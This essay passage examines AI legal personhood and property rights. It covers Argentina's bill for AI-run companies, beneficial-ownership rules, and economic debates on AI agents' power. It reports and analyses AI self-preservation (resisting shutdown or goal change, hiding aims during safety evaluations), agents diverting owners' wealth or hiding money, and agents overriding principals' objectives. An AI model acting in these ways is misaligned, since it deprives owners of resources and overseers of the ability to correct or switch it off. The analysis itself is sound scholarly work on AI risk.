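Argentina's government has tried to move in the opposite direction. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. In a newspaper article a few days later, he promoted the "non-human corporation", a company that would be run by AI agents or robots and would not need human shareholders, though it could have them. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarises his case.

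In Argentina the debate is mostly about two narrower terms, *sociedades automatizadas* (automated companies) and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Automated companies could use AI to carry out functions and make administrative decisions. A DAO runs on rules written into software and recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), DAOs could operate "totally or partially" without human direction under the original bill.

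Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even the DAO would have needed a human legal representative for any act that required a person's signature. It would also have needed a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

Suppose a promoter orders $30,000 worth of vending machines while setting up a DAO to run them. A year later, the DAO's software buys $400,000 of stock on credit and cannot pay. On Stanciuc's description, the promoter could be personally liable for the $30,000 if the DAO never paid for the machines. His liability would cover the setup period, when the software had made the fewest decisions. The suppliers of the stock could apparently claim only on the DAO's remaining assets.

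Milei regards limited liability as a precondition for companies in which AI exercises independent judgment. He compared his bill to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, and credits limited liability with making the Industrial Revolution possible. He cited the 2023 American case *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could be treated as a general partnership. In a general partnership, each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts, so someone who invested $1,000 might have to pay a judgment of $1 million.

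The American case is a good reason to give DAOs a proper legal form, because few people would join one on those terms. The comparison with 1602 is weaker because limited liability persuaded merchants to invest by protecting the rest of their property, and a company with no human shareholders has no investors to protect. Limiting liability there mainly benefits the people who launch the company, at the expense of those who deal with it.

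A DAO can also have limited liability without being a new kind of legal person. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission on trade law, compared national laws and found that no jurisdiction has made DAOs a wholly separate category of legal person. Countries fit them into existing forms, most often the limited liability company, the foundation or the association.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others. Lawyers and senators kept asking who would be legally responsible when an algorithm made the decision. The question is fair because, as LoPucki pointed out, the threat of prison does not deter software.

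The bill stalled until the government's senators revived it in committee in August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. Within days they conceded the main point. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said that automated companies would need someone responsible for them and that their management would have to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. El Día concluded that this ruled out a company without any human participation.

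That depends on how Congress writes the amendment. The responsible party may be a natural or legal person, and a company is a legal person. If the law lets one company supervise another, the supervisor might also be an automated company, with a third above it. A human would have to appear somewhere in the chain, but perhaps only as a representative who signs the papers. Requiring the last company in the chain to have a human director would prevent this.

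The lower house has a separate bill, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (SIMOSO), or "Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility". According to its summary, it would also allow automated companies and DAOs, but would require them to identify their real owners and would protect outsiders who deal with them. On 20 August the government's bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee, and neither chamber had voted on it.

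### Whom a bank or a registry has to name

Anti-money-laundering rules also apply when an AI works through a person or a company. An American bank that opens an account for an individual must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Software cannot truthfully supply any of these details, so the customer has to be a human or a company.

Since 2018, American banks have had to identify the people behind their corporate customers. These include anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to "control, manage, or direct" it. If five people own 20 per cent each, none reaches the threshold, and the bank may record only the manager.

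Companies' reports to the Treasury under the Corporate Transparency Act used a broader definition. An individual has "substantial control" if he is a senior officer, can appoint or remove the senior officers or most of the board, or has substantial influence over important decisions. An AI that makes all of a company's decisions fits the last description better than most human owners do. But the rule covers only individuals, meaning human beings, so the company does not have to report the AI.

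The rule does cover a human who acts as a nominee for software. Normally a nominee can leave his own name off the report if he is acting for another individual. A nominee for software has no other individual to name, so he must report himself if he manages or owns the company. His report would be accurate, but readers could not tell from it that he makes no decisions.

British law comes closer to covering cases where a person does whatever an AI tells him. A "shadow director" is a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. British companies must also register anyone who actually exercises "significant influence or control" over them, and official guidance gives the example of a person whose recommendations the majority shareholders almost always follow. These rules don't apply to an AI in the same role, because software is not a person. They would still apply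 to a human who used the AI to pass on his own instructions.

A company with no owners, like Bayern's, would still face some of these checks. Under EU rules, a company that cannot identify a human who owns or controls it must name its senior managers instead. The authorities can then question the managers, who may know very little about how the software makes decisions.

In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their owners. Before that, it had expected about 32 million companies to report. Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still have to report, but they can leave out American owners. A company formed in Delaware on an AI's advice therefore doesn't have to tell the Treasury who owns it. If the company opens a bank account, the bank still has to ask who controls it, but the company can avoid this by keeping its money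 in cryptocurrency instead.

An automated company from Argentina that registered to do business in Florida would have to report the humans who own or control it, including any foreigner who served as a senior officer. Milei has promised that the ultimate owners of such companies will be disclosed in Argentina too, but a company with no human shareholders might have only its legal representative to disclose.

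## Whether denying AI rights limits its economic power

The American bans are based on the assumption that AI systems will have less power over people if they cannot own anything. Whether this is true depends partly on the kind of power.

Suppose three retired teachers each let an AI agent invest their savings. Ana grows rich through AI when her savings quadruple, and she spends some of the money on a house that her agent advised against. Ben's savings also quadruple, but he defers to AI, approving whatever his agent proposes, and has not followed the accounts for years. Clara tells her agent to sell everything but cannot get her money back, either because a court holds that the money belongs to the agent or because the agent has hidden it. Her agent holds wealth against human wishes.

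A ban on AI ownership would not affect Ana or Ben, who own their savings. It would help Clara in court but not in finding hidden money. People who disagree about AI rights often worry about different members of this group.

### Why a ban might matter

Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026) sets out the case against AI personhood for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI. It quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears "corporations without humans that could become the most successful corporations in the world", lobbying politicians and suing people. Josh Harlan makes a similar argument in *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (The Hill, 2025). Harlan worries less about AI escaping human control than about AI systems quietly acquiring property and contracts until people cannot easily challenge them.

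The argument is strongest when one considers how wealth grows. People spend much of what they earn, and their heirs divide the rest. An AI system might do neither. Suppose AI systems own $1 for every $100 that humans own, and all this capital earns 10 per cent a year. If humans spend their returns and the AI systems reinvest theirs, the AI systems catch up in

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.10 ≈ 48 years

Courts would protect this wealth as they protect any owner's. The AI systems could also pay for lawsuits, and Brakel expects them to challenge even modest safeguards, such as a duty to label AI-generated content, and sometimes to win. People who later wanted the assets back would have to take them from a lawful owner.

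The calculation assumes that AI systems would be well paid, which is doubtful. If anyone can run another copy of an agent, the copies will compete for work until they earn little more than the cost of their chips and electricity. They will then have little to reinvest, so a right to own property will be worth less to them than to an agent that is hard to replace.

### People who would act for an AI anyway

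In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose most of their economic influence even if AI systems owned nothing. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide.

Suppose two freight companies each take in $100 million a year and would make a profit of $5 million if AI set all their routes and prices. One of them spends $4 million on people who check the AI's decisions, which leaves a profit of $1 million. If its rival cuts prices by 2 per cent, the rival still makes $3 million, but the careful company loses $1 million if it matches the cut. Unless the checks catch mistakes that would have cost more than $4 million, the careful company will be under pressure to stop checking.

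Other pressures also shift work from people to AI. Employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but owe AI systems almost nothing comparable. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, so over time fewer people could take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and they are the main reason companies cater to what ordinary people want to buy.

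Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept part of this argument even though they want AI systems to have rights. They write that a reasonably capable AI without rights could still gain resources by persuading people to help it, making promises or copying itself across the internet. LoPucki's criminal software would need only a registered company.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which humans gradually lose power, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable because companies that stop paying wages lose customers, and voters who lose their jobs may demand limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI-run companies would use their wealth to influence politics, and that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to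 its citizens. They seem to be right that competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, but it is much less certain that this would leave humans with no power at all.

### Keeping the assets recoverable

Legal ownership still matters even if people hand over most decisions to AI agents. As long as a person or company owns an agent and everything it manages, someone can lawfully switch it off, freeze its accounts and sell its stock.

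*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares a dangerous AI to a defective car. A carmaker can recall every car of a faulty model, but if AI systems were persons with fundamental rights, a recall would have to respect those rights. Suppose a company is running 40,000 copies of an agent and discovers that this version sends false invoices. The company can withdraw them all that evening if they are its property, but each copy may be entitled to a hearing if it is a person.

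*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and that courts resolve these conflicts through due process, which they could extend to AI. Due process would probably work for a slow dispute about money. It would be little use against a system that can copy itself elsewhere before a court can act, unless the law allowed shutdown before a hearing.

Keeping legal title with humans helps only if there is an owner who can act. The self-funding agent that Leibo and colleagues describe would have no such owner.

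A more serious drawback is that there may be very few owners. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks a handful of companies could come to control much of the world's cognitive labour. In the past, the rich and powerful needed other people as workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to accept public education and democracy. With capable AI and robots, they might no longer need them. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be disastrous. Barring AI systems from owning property would not prevent it, because everything the systems earned would go to their owners.

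### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue that treating AI systems as property would make them more dangerous. Their argument concerns future systems that are at least as capable as humans and whose goals partly conflict with their owners'. An owner whose AI shares 40 per cent of his goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its goals if he switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. Each side expects the other to strike and does best by striking early. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it expects to be switched off whatever it does.

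Salib and Goldstein would therefore let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI with an income would have something to lose, and courts could match the fine to the offence. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI would work like fining a person. But Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that the AI use money to pursue its goals and behave accordingly, not that it feel anything.

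They illustrate the argument with a game between humans and AI. Each side earns 4 points from every round of honest trade. A side that attacks while the other is trading gets 10 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 2. Over three rounds, trade beats attack:

3 × 4 = 12 > 10

The result depends on an odd assumption. An attacker ends up with 10 points whenever it attacks, even if it has already earned some from trade. If an AI could trade for two rounds, keep the proceeds and attack in the third, it would get

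4 + 4 + 10 = 18

Trade could still be the better choice if nobody knew which round was the last and both sides expected at least three more rounds. But peace would then last only while the AI expected to keep gaining from people. Even in the original game, a side that expects an attack should attack too, since attacking would earn it 2 points and trading would earn it none.

Salib and Goldstein think people and AI systems could keep gaining from trade for a long time, even if AI systems become better than people at everything. Suppose an AI can maintain a server in one hour and a technician needs ten. If the AI's hour is worth $10,000 in research and the technician charges $50 an hour, the AI saves $9,500 by hiring the technician. The argument fails if the AI has all the computing time it could want, or if it would rather have the energy and land that people need to live.

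They also concede that rights could make matters worse. An AI that could not have won a conflict might use its earnings to become strong enough to win one. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to report how they use computing power. They would also deny them rights to reproduction and privacy, since a system that could copy itself freely and in secret would upset the balance.

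*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should have an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Such a right would weaken the case for using rights to deter AIs from breaking the law, because an AI has much less to lose if no court may take its computers.

The dispute over whether rights make people safer is mainly about moderately powerful AI systems. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make little difference to the danger from a system that people can easily control, or from one that can easily defeat them. They would still grant rights early, as a sign of good faith. If this proved a mistake, they expect people to unite and withdraw the rights after a frightening incident. That seems optimistic, because by then AI systems might own a good deal of property, and many people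 might depend on them for work or income.

Some advocates of AI rights would accept a peaceful loss of human dominance. They point out that many landowning aristocrats stayed comfortable after industrialists overtook them. But the aristocrats owned their estates, and most people today would have far less to live on if they lost their wages.

### How much an agent can divert

A simple model helps to show what a ban on ownership changes. It is only an illustration. An owner has an agent that produces 100 a year and diverts some of this to aims of its own, such as extra computing time or favours for customers. The best replacement would produce 70, and switching would cost 10. The owner keeps the agent as long as

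output − diversion ≥ replacement's output − switching cost

so the most that the agent can divert is

(100 − 70) + 10 = 40

At that point the owner receives 60, the same amount he would have left after switching. He may know he is losing 40 a year and still have no better choice.

If he does not notice the diversion, he may put up with more, because he might blame a bad market for his low receipts and assume that a replacement would struggle too. If he thinks a replacement would produce only 55, the limit rises to 55.

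An agent can divert less from its owner when the owner can easily switch to a good replacement. Suppose the agent produces 100. If a rival would produce 95 and switching would cost 2, the agent can take up to 7 before the owner gains by replacing it. A rival that also diverts wealth limits the agent less. If the rival would produce 70 but divert 20, and switching would cost 10, the owner would get only 40 from it, so the agent can take up to 60.

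| Situation | What the owner expects from a replacement | Switching cost | Most the agent can divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| The owner blames the market | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| A good, cheap rival | 95 | 2 | 7 |
| A rival that also diverts | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The owner would be worse off if every available agent were a copy of the same model. Each copy would divert as much as the last, so he would gain nothing by switching between them. His alternative would be human staff. If they could produce only 30 and switching still cost 10, the agent could divert up to 80 before he would gain by replacing it.

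These calculations do not depend on the owner's legal right to the money. An agent without rights can divert as much each year as one with rights, if both are equally hard to replace. The owner's right matters once he discovers the diversion. If the agent has diverted 40 a year for ten years and has no rights, the owner can claim whatever is left of the 400. If the law treats the 400 as the agent's own property, he can only stop further payments.

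A government that wanted to limit what AI agents can take would have to do more than ban them from owning property. It could make it easy for businesses to move their records to another supplier, and keep the suppliers independent of one another. Carvalho also considers competition policy a critical tool, though mainly because of the power of the AI companies.

### How AI systems differ from slaves

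AI systems only partly share the circumstances in which slaves gained control of other people's money. Roman owners relied mainly on the slaves' hope of freedom and fear of punishment to control them. An AI agent may want neither money nor freedom, which lowers the risk, since an agent with no use for wealth will not hoard it. But if the agent does have aims of its own, its owner can't use hope of freedom or fear of punishment to control it.

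Slaves were also few compared with the copies of an AI system that a data centre can run, and when they died, their funds returned to their owners. An AI system can keep running for as long as somebody pays for its servers, and Brakel notes that it can become thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight, all with essentially the same interests. Such copies might find it easy to act together, which probably raises the risk more than any other difference between slaves and AI systems. The mamluks could take Egypt partly because they had trained as comrades, but copies of one model would not need to have met.

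Owners of AI systems also have some large advantages. A developer can test an agent in a thousand invented situations before anyone trusts it with money, and change its character if it fails, which no Roman could do with his cashier. The owner can then record everything the agent does and switch it off in a moment. These powers are incomplete, and Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models resisted attempts to change their goals or hid their aims during safety evaluations. In the business trials, though, the owners had no reported difficulty cutting off their agents.

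Owners find it harder to supervise agents who work quickly. Hesicus, the slave at Puteoli, made two loans in a week, and his owner could have checked both after returning. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large in scale and complex for people to oversee closely. A company that relies on its agents for orders, prices and payroll may also be unable to switch them off without seriously disrupting its business.

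An AI agent working alone for an attentive owner is therefore probably easier to control than a slave was, but many copies working for owners who have stopped checking on them may be harder.

### What economists know about agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that about fifty years of economic research on agents with their own aims gives little reason to expect a catastrophe from AI. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints, and that some would come to seek influence for themselves.

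Hanson treats this as an agency problem. An agent whose principal cannot see everything may earn a "rent", which is pay above the minimum it would have worked for. He expects such rents, and the principal's other losses, to grow roughly in proportion to the work. If a principal gets 100 from his agents and loses 10 to them, he might get 200 and lose 20 once they become twice as productive, which would still leave him better off.

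Hanson also finds no evidence that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and principals' losses in these models are typically modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom would be better off with less capable ministers.

According to the same research, however, agents are harder to manage under certain conditions, for example when their actions are hidden, when they are hard to replace or when they can easily coordinate. Some of these conditions seem likely to apply to AI, so Hanson's general point about intelligence is less reassuring than it first appears.

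Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals that can stop agents from abusing their power. Human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, and Armstrong would not count on institutions to catch powerful AI systems. The child ruler's ministers may behave well because they fear a court or one another, but no such fear protected the sultan Turanshah from his father's mamluks, who killed him.

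Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (February 2020). Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually high rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them and use them later to gain influence over the future. Economic models of agency estimate how much an agent can take, but not what it does with the money afterwards. Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research neither supports Christiano's scenario nor counts against it, though new models could help show how much AI agents might take.

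Hanson objected that he had claimed less than they said, and had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI agents differ radically from human ones. He also complained that people can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions might be wrong. That is a fair response to vague criticism, but Armstrong had named a particular assumption and given a reason to think it might fail.

The two sides disagreed less about the growth of AI wealth than they seemed to. Hanson had already granted that AI systems might accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, depending on how markets and property rights were set up. He regarded this as a familiar worry, separate from Christiano's. But Christiano's scenario also requires only that agents earn modest rents and save them for long enough, as in the calculation with 10 per cent returns. Without rights, the agents would have to hide those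 savings or find people to hold them.

A reader of Carlier and Davidson's article asked why AI agents would earn any rents, since competing agents would bid them away. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had overstated the point, and changed their text to say that AI agents could earn some rents. They still thought it very plausible that AI agents would, because competition is almost never perfect. In the diversion model, perfect competition corresponds to the case with a good, cheap rival, and imperfect competition to the starting case.

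Others have since applied the economics of agency to AI more directly. Kolt uses it and agency law to analyse how people might govern AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) looks at AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and finds that economists had already defined several of the behaviours that AI researchers were inventing names for.

A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Both models are now old, and a shopping task is weak evidence of what an agent would do after ten years in charge of a business.
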